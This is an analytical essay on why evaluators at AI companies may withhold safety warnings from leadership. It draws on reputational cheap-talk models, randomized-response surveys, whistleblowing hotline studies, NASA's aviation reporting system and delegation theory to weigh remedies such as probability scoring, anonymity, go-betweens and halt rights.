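Say that leadership thinks 80% of evaluators share its aims and 20% are alarmists who always warn. Half of all models are dangerous, and an evaluator's tests point the right way 80% of the time. If evaluators who share leadership's aims report honestly, each report changes leadership's opinion of its author:

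| What the evaluator reports | What the model turns out to be | Chance that she shares leadership's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 80% |
| "Dangerous" | Dangerous | 76% |
| "Dangerous" | Harmless | 44% |
| "Harmless" | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning lowers her standing slightly, because alarmists warn about every dangerous model. If she calls a dangerous model harmless, her standing rises to 100%, because an alarmist would never call it harmless.

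Even an evaluator who isn't vain has reason to protect her reputation, because she wants leadership to act on her later warnings and it responds less to people whose aims it suspects. Leaders who fully trust her aims would respond to a later warning with a precaution of 0.80, while leaders who see a 44% chance that her aims are trustworthy would choose 0.59. But suppressing today's warning would triple the expected loss from today's decision, from 0.17 to 0.52. With these numbers, she would suppress it only if later decisions mattered more than 35 times as much to her as this one. If leadership suspected half of its evaluators, that threshold would fall to 12 times.

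Once sincere evaluators start to hold back, a larger share of the remaining warnings comes from alarmists. Each warning then damages its author's standing more and influences leadership less. Morris proves that if sincere advisers care enough about their standing, their reports convey nothing. He builds on Loury's (1994) argument that the people most loyal to a community are the most careful not to offend it, so anyone who does offend it looks disloyal.

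Reputation also has benefits in the same model, because it makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps the decision-maker work out who is biased. Morris finds that either benefit can outweigh the lost warnings, but neither always does.

What staff avoid saying depends on which bias leaders fear. If leaders suspected testers of wanting to ship, even sincere testers would hesitate to reassure them. Chen and Ishida (2015) show in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* that unbiased experts may also take the unpopular side to protect their reputations.

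Events in September 2026 suggest that staff at AI companies had been warning each other more freely than they warned the public. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Roy Bahat, an investor, told the newspaper that researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". In Morris's model, warnings from such researchers should carry the most weight. But the group chat message doesn't show what Coxon's colleagues had already told executives, so they may have been candid with executives and held back only in public.

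### Looking wrong

Even when nobody doubts an evaluator's aims, she may hesitate to give a warning that will probably turn out to be wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study experts who care only about seeming well informed. The audience hears an expert's report, later learns the truth, and judges her by comparing the two.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and a tester's results are right 80% of the time. Out of 100 models, her tests flag 4 of the 5 dangerous ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 23 alarms, or 17%, are correct, so the tester knows that a flagged model is probably harmless. If she wants to look accurate, she says "safe" whatever the result, and leadership learns nothing from her.

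Her silence increases the company's losses. Suppose the company loses 100 when it releases a dangerous model and 10 when it delays a model to fix it. With no information, leadership releases everything and loses an average of 5 per model. If it heard about every alarming result and delayed those models, it would lose an average of only 3.3, even though 19 of the 23 delays would be unnecessary.

A tester who wants to look accurate will report truthfully only if each possible result is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Here the test is right 80% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike, and q is the share of models that are dangerous. An alarm meets the condition if 0.8q is at least 0.2(1 − q), so q must be at least 20%. A reassuring result meets it if 0.8(1 − q) is at least 0.2q, so q must be at most 80%.

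| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a reassuring result is right | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 99% | Always "safe" |
| 20% | 50% | 94% | The truth, just barely |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | The truth |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | The truth, just barely |
| 95% | 99% | 17% | Always "dangerous" |

More accurate testers can report honestly over a wider range of shares of dangerous models, but if 5% of models are dangerous, a tester would have to be right 95% of the time to report honestly.

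We can also calculate how much reporting an alarming result damages a tester's reputation. Suppose half of all testers are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%, and leadership takes reports at face value. If a tester reports her alarming result, leadership will on average put the chance that she is one of the better testers at 30%, compared with 51% if she says "safe".

She gains no protection if leadership delays the model and never learns whether she was right. Leadership still puts her chance of being one of the better testers at 30%, because better testers raise fewer alarms when danger is rare. Inventing an alarm is also slightly safer when nobody checks it. A tester who raises an alarm after a reassuring result can expect a rating of 30% if nobody checks and 25% if somebody does. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, analyse a related case, in which a decision-maker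 may cancel a reform that an expert recommended and then can't find out whether it would have worked. Less well-informed experts recommend the reform more often when it might be cancelled.

When results are graded more finely than "safe" or "dangerous", Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that fully honest reporting is an equilibrium only in special cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme reading looks like a mistake. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. Reports can therefore lack detail even when staff and leadership want the same level of precaution.

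A second tester with independent results has the same incentives as the first. If testers hear each other's answers, they can stop reporting honestly. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, so testers start out honest. Once two have said "safe", the chance that the model is dangerous is only 6%, and a third tester who finds something alarming will also say "safe".

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory by varying how uncertain the truth was and what evaluators believed about the reporters' strategy. Reporters were more truthful when the truth was more uncertain, which fits the rule above. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The results support the predicted direction of the effect, though professionals with careers at stake might respond more strongly.

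Leadership may never learn whether reports about the gravest risks were correct, and then has little to compare them with except its own opinion. In Prendergast's (1993) analysis, a manager who rewards findings that match her own view gives her staff a reason to guess that view and report it. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, the manager's hunch is right 70% of the time and a tester's results are right 80% of the time. An honest tester agrees with the manager 62% of the time. A tester who repeats the hunch always agrees with her, but she is then right only 70% of the time, instead of the 80% she could have reached by relying on honest results.

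### Who gets celebrated

The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes video testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers said AI laboratories celebrated employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had been growing more siloed and that she had found it harder to shape the technology's direction.

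Reputation could suppress candour even at a company that means well. An executive who praises visible success will end up praising the people who build new models, because nobody can see a disaster that a warning prevented. Most warnings may also be false alarms, even when leadership is right to act on every one. The executive may therefore unintentionally discourage people from raising concerns.

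The testimonies are weak evidence about how common the problem is. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (Smartmania) reports that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews and had found participants through its own contacts. Palisade concedes that the sample isn't representative, and safety staff are over-represented in it. People who feel overlooked may also be more willing to appear. The interviews show that some researchers saw a difference in status, but they can't show whether people who speak up lose pay or promotions.

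One participant, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Smartmania compares this with a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had 1,489 respondents. Their median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was also 10%, although only about a tenth of the people invited took part. A view that sounds extreme in a meeting may therefore be common among researchers, and someone who doesn't know this may keep quiet for fear of standing out.

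### Leadership's name for listening

Staff also judge leaders. An evaluator who expects leadership to ignore her has little reason to risk her standing on a warning, even if nobody would retaliate. Leaders can promise to listen, but their promises face the difficulty that Fudenberg and colleagues describe. If staff think insincere executives are the most eager to make this promise, they won't trust it, and a sincere executive may not bother to make it.

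Leaders can earn a reputation for keeping their word only if they make promises that staff can check. The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. Until rivals slow down, staff can't tell from OpenAI's conduct whether he meant it. A promise to answer every serious warning in writing within two weeks would be far more modest, but staff would know by the deadline whether leadership had kept it.

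A firm that breaks a promise its staff can check risks losing them. Fudenberg and colleagues cite the investment bank First Boston, which lost more than a dozen managing directors in the early 1990s after it paid smaller bonuses than it had promised.

How leaders treat false alarms also shows whether they are listening. In the 5% case, a leader who acts on every alarm delays 19 harmless models for every 4 dangerous ones. If he complains about each unnecessary delay, testers will reasonably conclude that he would rather not hear from them. He could instead tell them beforehand that he expects about five alarms in six to be false.

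### Rewarding good judgement

Leadership can remove much of the pressure to say "safe" by asking testers for a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose it penalises each tester by the squared gap between her stated probability of danger and the outcome, which is 1 if the model proves dangerous and 0 if it proves safe. In the 5% case, a tester with an alarming result can expect a penalty of 0.174 if she says 0%, and 0.144, the lowest possible, if she says 17%. Over many forecasts, leadership can also check her calibration, meaning whether about 17% of the models she rated at 17% proved dangerous.

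But leadership has to stick to the formula. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who know how able they are will exaggerate if the audience takes their stated beliefs at face value, because more able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. If testers think that promotions go to whoever sounds most certain, they will stop reporting estimates such as 17%.

A company that prefers simple verdicts can give more credit for a correct alarm than for a correct reassurance. In the 5% case, testers do best by being honest if a correct alarm earns between about 5 and 76 times as much credit as a correct reassurance. Below that range they hide alarms, and above it they invent them.

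Both schemes need outcomes to check reports against, and these are scarce. It takes about 40 checked reports to distinguish a tester who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. With one report for each of four major releases a year, that would take ten years. Testers could build a record sooner by forecasting results they will see within days, such as how many of the next 40 attempted break-ins will succeed after a colleague improves the attack. Leadership should also keep testing the models it delays, or it will never learn which warnings were correct.

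Leadership could also plant models it knows to be dangerous among those that testers evaluate. If it adds 19 of these to every 100 ordinary models, the dangerous share rises from 5% to just over 20%, which is enough for honest verdicts if testers can't tell which models are planted. Leadership knows which ones are planted, so it would still treat an alarm about an ordinary model as 17% likely to be right. Convincing planted models would be expensive to build for major releases, so this method suits smaller and more frequent tests.

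When no outcome will ever show whether a tester was right, leadership can judge her method instead. A reviewer can check whether she tried hard enough to make the model succeed and whether a colleague could repeat her work. It is better to hide the result until the review is finished, because a reviewer who knows it may look for faults only when it is unwelcome, which would again reward testers for agreeing with the boss. It is also better to have testers write down their findings before they hear each other's.

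These methods don't help an evaluator whom leadership suspects of being an alarmist, because even her correct warnings count against her. Morris points out that a decision-maker might do better by committing to read each report without considering what earlier ones suggested about the adviser's aims. Leaders would find that hard, since they can't easily forget who warned them. A more practical step is to require every evaluation to include the strongest case for delay, so that leadership can infer nothing about an evaluator's aims from her writing one. Leadership would also learn less about the danger from a case that everyone has to make, so evaluators would need to state separately how likely they think the danger is.

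## Do anonymity and protection from retaliation produce better information?

An evaluator who fears the consequences of giving a warning can report anonymously or rely on a rule against retaliation. Either makes her more willing to report, but leadership may not learn more from an anonymous report, because her name would have made it more believable.

Suppose getting a danger investigated is worth 2 units to an employee, and a resentful manager could do her 10 units of harm. She reports only if she thinks the chance of retaliation is below 20%. If a protection rule would fully compensate her in the 40% of cases where she could prove retaliation, the expected harm from retaliation falls to 6 units, and she reports if the chance is below 33%. The rule helps least against quiet reprisals, such as a withheld promotion, because they are hard to prove.

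According to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023) found that people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered big falls in employment and earnings for at least five years. The violence itself may have caused some of these losses.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose two companies have 100 teams each. In the first, 10 teams have a serious hidden problem, and staff report it in 80% of those teams. In the second, 40 teams have one, but staff are afraid and report it in only 10% of them. Leadership hears of eight problems at the first company and four at the second. Among the teams that report nothing, about 2% have a problem at the first company and 38% at the second, yet the second company looks twice as safe if leadership takes few complaints as good news.

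A fall in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* covers a programme in which flight crews and others report safety events. Reports fell to 2,079 in 2025, and the foundation took this as a sign that its members' precautions were working. It also promised to check that "reporting fatigue" wasn't the cause.

### How a quick response exposes its author

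*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an offender, a witness, and a principal who can intervene. The offender can threaten to retaliate against the witness if the principal intervenes.

Suppose a product lead skips a required test, which saves him work worth 1, and one engineer knows about it. He threatens to block her promotion if investigators turn up. Doing so would leave him worse off by 6, in trouble and lost goodwill. If leadership investigates only after a report, he will know she talked when investigators arrive. But if the threat works, she stays silent, nobody investigates, and he loses nothing because he never has to carry it out.

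If leadership also investigates one in five of the teams that have reported nothing, investigators will sometimes arrive even though the engineer kept quiet, and the product lead can't tell whether she reported. To maintain his threat, he has to punish her whenever they come, which costs him 1.2 on average, more than he saved by skipping the test. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that people stop reporting when leadership's response depends too closely on their reports.

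Random investigations take up innocent teams' time, but they are a better way to protect witnesses than ignoring some real reports, which no company should do when the report concerns a danger of mass casualties.

Requiring a second witness before acting can make reports less informative. Suppose a company dismisses any executive whom two testers accuse of pressing them to soften results. A careful executive then presses only one. That tester can guess that nobody else will come forward, so reporting would expose her to retaliation without getting the executive dismissed. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) finds that reports can become almost uninformative in this way when the punishment is severe. One remedy in the paper is a lighter punishment, because the offender then has less reason to make sure that each victim is alone.

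Managers may also switch to conduct that nobody will report. In Sarnoff and Sayed's model (*Misconduct in Organizations*, 2025), easier reporting can harm employees for this reason. An executive who no longer dares to order a result removed might keep asking for reruns instead.

### Hiding one answer among many

Garbling protects respondents by adding random noise to their answers at a known rate. Suppose a company asks all its staff whether they know of a serious safety problem that leadership has missed. The system records every "yes" correctly, but it records one "no" in five, chosen at random, as "yes". Anyone recorded as answering "yes" can then say that they answered "no" and the system changed it.

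If 10 out of 100 staff have a concern and answer "yes", and the system changes 18 of the 90 "no" answers to "yes", then 28% of the records are "yes". Leadership can recover the true rate by subtracting the 20% that would be "yes" if nobody had a concern and dividing by 0.8, which gives 10%. But only 36% of the "yes" records (10 out of 28) reflect a real concern.

Adding more noise protects staff better but makes leadership's estimate less accurate. The table assumes that 10% of people have a concern. The typical error is one standard error, in percentage points in either direction.

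| "No" answers recorded as "yes" | Records that read "yes" | Chance that a "yes" is real | Typical error, 30 people | Typical error, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 5 | 0.7 |
| One in ten | 19% | 53% | 8 | 1.0 |
| One in five | 28% | 36% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Two in five | 46% | 22% | 15 | 1.9 |

If a survey garbles answers by randomly recording one "no" in five as "yes", the error in the estimate for a team of 30 is about as large as the rate being measured. One worried person raises the expected number of "yes" records from 6 to 6.8, while chance alone moves it by about 2 either way. Garbling therefore suits common problems in large groups, but leadership would usually miss a rare warning from one person.

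The typical error falls to about 6 points if the system fixes the amount of noise by picking exactly six of the 30 people in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they answer. A seventh "yes" then proves that somebody has a concern, without proving who, but leadership still doesn't learn what the concern is. An evaluator who suspects that a patient attacker would succeed more often needs a paragraph to explain why, and a system could hide that paragraph only by mixing it with invented ones that looked equally expert.

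### An experiment in two garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers feared they knew about only a fraction of what their supervisors were doing. In an earlier survey of 1,500 garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1.1% said they had experienced it, which suggests that workers underreport their own experiences. Several people can witness one incident, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

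Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them, physically harassed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. They told the workers that senior management would see the results. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. For the others, the system recorded one in five "no" answers as "yes", which the interviewer explained beforehand.

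| Type of harassment | Rate when asked directly | Increase with garbling (percentage points) | 95% range for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 0.5 to 8.6 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 0.8 to 7.9 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 1.1 to 8.4 |

Estimated reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled, but the ranges are wide, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Not asking some workers for their supervisor's name or production line didn't clearly increase reporting, and it kept the company from finding out which teams had a problem. Spending time to build rapport had no clear overall effect either.

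Nobody could check the answers, and the interviewers could not reach about a third of the workers they called. Garbling seems unlikely to have made many workers invent harassment, since they gained nothing by it in an interview. That could change once a company acts on the answers. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might respond to garbling with harsher retaliation, and that workers might start to accuse managers who behave well. They suggest starting with mild consequences, adding noise until people are willing to complain, and only then increasing the consequences while keeping the reports equally informative.

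Garbled answers can justify only mild consequences, because some of the supervisors they implicate are innocent. VoxDev suggests training or a more thorough yearly review, with further investigation before dismissing anyone. Similarly, an AI company could respond to a recorded "yes" by having a second team look at the project's tests.

The experiment also found that victims were isolated within their teams. In 72% of teams at least one worker reported threats, but only 17% of those teams had a second worker who did. For sexual harassment the figures were 40% and 8%. A company that waited for complaints from two workers on the same team before acting would have missed most of these cases.

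### Do companies with busy hotlines do better?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal reporting, covering nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Stubben and Welch got the data from NAVEX, which sells hotlines. They wanted to know whether a company that receives many reports has more problems or hears about them sooner.

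Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier draft of the study, companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

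This is good evidence against treating a quiet hotline as a success. Many leadership teams treat it as one, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, which describes executives whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach zero reports by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

Stubben and Welch's study is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm. It didn't assign companies to use hotlines more, and the heavier users also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed, so they might face fewer lawsuits with or without a hotline. Stubben and Welch also couldn't read the reports, 55% of which concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 8% concerned workplace safety, and reporting a hazard such as a blocked fire exit is very different from reporting a judgement about what a new model could do.

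Leadership can learn even less about a small team by counting its reports. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) found that the median company received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a safety team of 60 would file about one report a year across all subjects, and by chance it would file none in more than a third of years.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

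US aviation has used confidentiality and limited immunity for 50 years. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly crashed on the same approach six weeks earlier, but their warning hadn't reached the TWA crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system began on April 15, 1976, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

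The FAA asked NASA to run the reporting system because it recognised that people would not trust a system run by an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew give NASA their names when they report, so NASA can call them with questions. It removes identifying details before adding their accounts to a public database. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension as long as she reported the event within ten days, but it can still put the violation on her record. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or any pilot the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA also can't use the report itself to discipline her, unless it concerns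 an accident or a crime.

The deadline makes the immunity valuable to people who don't yet know whether anyone noticed their mistake. An AI company could copy this by promising not to punish an engineer who accidentally skips a test and reports it within ten days. Someone who skips it on purpose, or waits until a colleague finds out, would not be protected.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month at first, 8,841 a month in 2023, and more than two million in total. This 22-fold increase in monthly reports doesn't measure a change in how dangerous flying is, because more people now fly, more of them know about the system, and airlines pass on their own safety reports electronically. Pilots who think they have broken a rule also have more reason to file than those who just saw something odd.

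Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often a hazard occurs or whether it is becoming more common. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency doesn't verify the reports but passes the information to authorities who can investigate. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) describes a similar limit in the foundation's own programme, whose reports can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but can't measure how much the risk has changed. It is also hard to estimate how many accidents NASA's system has prevented, because there is no comparable country or period without it.

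Two advantages of NASA's reporting system would be difficult to reproduce inside an AI company. NASA has no say over a pilot's career, and it can hide each pilot among about 100,000 others who report every year.

### What leadership loses without a name

If an evaluator reports anonymously, leadership can't discount her later reports after catching her in a lie. She also can't stake anything on her report, such as some of her team's halt-days, without revealing who she is. Her report is again a one-off with nothing at stake, so with a bias of 0.1 it can convey at most two grades of severity.

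But anonymity also removes her incentive to look accurate. In the earlier example where 5% of models are dangerous, anonymous reports of every alarming result would cut the company's loss from 5 to 3.3 per model. That gain disappears if employees also use the anonymous form to raise baseless alarms about another 17 harmless models in every 100. Stubben and Welch mention that some baseless alarms may come from employees who expect to lose their jobs and complain to gain legal protection.

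Hiding the author can even help when staff lean in different directions. On the two-grade form, leadership loses an average of 0.031 when it knows the author's bias, whether that bias is 0.1 or −0.1. If both biases are equally likely and leadership can't tell which one the author has, the average loss falls to 0.026. Leadership then has no reason to discount reports in one particular direction, so staff have less of a discount to make up for. Anonymity brings no such benefit if everyone on the team leans the same way.

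Leadership can't easily ask someone who reports anonymously what she meant. Some hotlines let reporters answer questions through a numbered mailbox, but only if they come back to check it. Not being able to follow up is a small problem for a complaint about stolen laptops but a serious one when the reporter suspects that 6 successes in 40 attempts understate what a model can do, because leadership needs to know what she saw in the other 34 attempts.

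Those details may also identify her. Of 30 people on a safety team, perhaps four watched the failed attempts, and only one of those four argued about the attempts in last week's meeting. An AI company's anonymous line can't prevent this. She could leave out the details, but then leadership would have little reason to believe her. And if she has already raised the concern openly and nobody acted on it, she can't raise it again anonymously.

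### What a trusted go-between can add

A go-between can keep an employee's name from leadership and still question her, inspect her test log and tell leadership, for example, that four of her last five warnings proved right. Corbett, Warner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sexual harassment at work* that people who had experienced harassment wanted an independent body to report to. Independence doesn't guarantee candour, though, and Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the risks when outside reviewers examine an AI company.

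A go-between who doesn't check warnings can still help by sometimes failing to pass them on. Suppose staff have a bias of 0.3, which is large enough that direct reports convey no information.

Now suppose staff tell a go-between whether severity is above or below 0.1. He passes on every "low" correctly but changes about 7% of "high" reports to "low", and everyone knows this. Because a "low" may have started as a "high", leadership responds to it with a precaution of 0.25. It responds to "high" with 0.55. Staff who find a severity of 0.1 want a precaution of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so staff who find a lower severity prefer to say "low" and those who find a higher one prefer to say "high". Leadership's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.071.

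Goltsman and colleagues (2009) showed that the lowest average loss any go-between can achieve for leadership in this setting is b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias and is at most 0.5.

| Bias (b) | Leadership's loss, direct report | Leadership's loss, best go-between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 |
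| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 |

Random errors therefore help very little when staff and leadership nearly agree, and most when the bias is just large enough to make direct reports worthless. They also cause the wrong kind of mistake when a model is dangerous, because 7% of warnings about the gravest risks would reach leadership as "low". A company would do better to appoint a go-between who can question authors and check their evidence, and to have that person pass on every serious warning.

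He might also control what staff know when they report. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses an AI assistant that passes information between two workers, and notes that a human could also do this job. In the model, workers sometimes report facts truthfully only if they learn about the wider project after reporting. An evaluator might find it easier to report 6 successes in 40 if nobody has told her that the company will delay the release at 7.

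According to earlier research that Sinchaisri and Wang review, go-betweens with their own aims have reasons to distort what they pass on. A manager who wants the model released on time is a poor choice of go-between, and an outside reviewer who hopes to be hired again next year may not be much better. NASA avoided most of this problem because it didn't employ the pilots, punish them, or take payment from the airlines.

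## What makes leadership act on what it is told?

Employees decide whether to give a warning partly by remembering what happened to the last one. Suppose 100 employees each know of a different safety problem, and getting it fixed is worth 2 units to each of them. Reporting takes effort and loses them goodwill, and this burden is spread evenly across employees from 0 to 2 units. If leadership acts on 80% of reports, a report is worth 1.6 units on average, so 80 people report and leadership fixes 64 problems. If it acts on only 20%, a quarter as often, 20 people report and leadership fixes 4 problems, one-sixteenth as many.

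When leadership under-reacts to reports, people who keep reporting have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose severity is rated from 0 to 1, and leadership takes only half the precaution a report calls for. An evaluator who only wants precaution to match severity must then report a severity of 0.4 as 0.8. She reports anything above 0.5 as 1, so leadership can no longer tell 0.55 from 0.95.

### Letting staff decide

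Leadership can avoid both problems by handing the decision to the people who know most. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by asking them for a report, as long as the conflict of interest between them is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the running example, staff with a bias of 0.1 would choose a precaution of θ + 0.1 if leadership let them decide. Leadership would lose 0.010 each time, compared with 0.031 when it decides for itself after a two-grade report. Staff would have no reason to exaggerate, because they would not need to persuade anyone.

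A cap improves on this. If staff may choose any precaution up to 0.9, they choose the level they prefer for severities up to 0.8 and choose 0.9 for anything more severe. This lowers leadership's average loss to 0.0087. The best cap is always 1 − b.

| Bias (b) | Leadership decides after a free report | Staff decide freely | Staff decide under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
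| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, leadership would rather ignore staff than let them decide freely. Letting staff decide up to a cap still helps until the bias reaches 0.5. If staff want less precaution than leadership does, the limit is a minimum instead of a cap. A company should therefore set a minimum level of safeguards if it lets product teams choose their own, and a maximum if it lets its safety team choose.

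In practice, a cap might be a limited right to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that even junior technical staff in a government AI project should be able to halt a training run immediately, with longer halts requiring more senior approval. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord that stops production. She concedes that someone could use the power for sabotage, and suggests a weaker version in which staff request a halt and a risk team quickly reviews the request.

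Delegating to staff can be worse than ignoring them, even when their bias is small, if dangerous models are rare. *Relational Delegation*, a 2004 working paper by Alonso and Matouschek, considers severities that cluster near zero. If the average severity is 0.05 and staff have a bias of 0.1, leadership does best by ignoring staff and choosing a precaution of 0.05 every time. Its average loss is then about 0.0025, a quarter of the loss under free delegation. But a rare model with a severity of 0.9 would also get a precaution of 0.05. This adds little to the average loss because such models almost never occur in the example and the loss is only the square of the gap, though few people would judge a catastrophe that way.

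Delegation also adds nothing to some yes-or-no decisions. Suppose leadership would delay a model if its severity exceeded 0.5, while staff would delay it above 0.4. If staff recommend a delay whenever severity is above 0.4, and release otherwise, severity averages 0.7 when they recommend a delay and 0.2 when they recommend release, so leadership follows both recommendations. Staff get the outcome they want without formal authority. *Accept or Reject* reaches the same conclusion for a decision-maker with no information of her own, and contrasts it with Dessein's result for decisions on a continuous scale.

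Dessein found that keeping a veto when delegating usually leaves a leader worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Staff who expect a veto have to consider whether their proposals will get past it, so they again have an incentive to slant what they say. Still, a board is unlikely to give up its veto over a model that might kill people, and it would be hard to argue that it should.

Dessein also found that it is sometimes best to delegate to an intermediary. Suppose staff have a bias of 0.3, so their free reports convey nothing to leadership. A head of safety with a bias of 0.15 is close enough to them to get a two-grade report. If she makes the decision, leadership loses an average of 0.066, compared with 0.083 if it decides alone. Capped delegation to staff would reduce the loss further, to 0.054, but leadership might find it easier to trust a colleague.

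Leadership can also keep the main decision and hand over a related one. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that an informed person reveals more about one activity if she controls another that complements it. For example, leadership might decide how long to delay a model and let evaluators decide how to use the time. These decisions complement each other reasonably well, because extra weeks are worth more when people who know the model's weaknesses plan the tests.

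### Managers prefer to keep the decision

Managers favour delegation much less than theory predicts. In the laboratory experiment in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers chose among three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations applied. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Managers could either ask the worker for a message and then decide themselves, or rule out any projects they didn't trust the worker with and let the worker choose from the rest.

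Managers kept the decision 63% of the time when the conflict situation came up in 25% of rounds, and 71% of the time when it came up in 60% of rounds. In some later rounds, managers could delegate only by allowing all three projects, and they kept the decision 85% of the time when conflict was moderately likely and 94% of the time when it was most likely.

This caution didn't cost managers much. Earlier in the experiment, when they had no choice about who decided, managers earned significantly more by making the decision themselves at the middle level of conflict, with no clear difference at the other two levels. Workers who could choose freely when interests conflicted picked the project that hurt the manager in roughly 75% to 87% of cases. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed, so a manager who kept the decision still learned a good deal.

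Restrictions caused little resentment. When managers had ruled out the project that both sides wanted, workers could spite them by choosing the worse of the remaining two, but did so in only 3% to 10% of cases. An executive who is reluctant to delegate might therefore agree to a narrow right to halt work, even if she would refuse a broader one. However, the subjects were playing for about 25 euros, and a safety team that loses an argument about mass casualties may feel more resentment.

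### Authority on loan

A leader who delegates can usually take the decision back. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, analyse leaders whose promise not to interfere is credible only because they value future cooperation. In the working paper, a long-lived leader deals with a series of advisers who each stay for one round, and everybody learns the true severity at the end of each round. If she overrules one, later advisers give her only the coarse reports they would give in a one-off meeting.

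With a bias of 0.1, overruling staff gains the leader at most 0.01 this round but leaves her worse off by 0.022 in each later round, the difference between 0.031 and 0.0087. She therefore keeps her word if her discount factor is at least 0.31. The minimum discount factor rises to 0.56 for a bias of 0.2 and 0.75 for a bias of 0.3.

Like staff's honesty, the leader's promise is weakest on the biggest decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, she would still overrule staff on a decision more than about 20 times as important as usual. Staff who expect this would exaggerate on that decision. If leadership wants staff to have the final say on the most dangerous models, it needs something stronger than goodwill, such as a rule that only the board can change.

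A less patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.2, can't credibly promise to let staff decide, but she can promise to add 0.05 to whatever precaution she would otherwise choose. Staff can then report in three grades instead of two, and her average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.018, including the loss from the extra precaution.

### Fixing the response before the test

A safety framework puts a promise of this kind in writing. If leadership keeps the promise, an evaluator knows before she starts that a serious finding, such as evidence that a model can help novices build a biological weapon, will have consequences.

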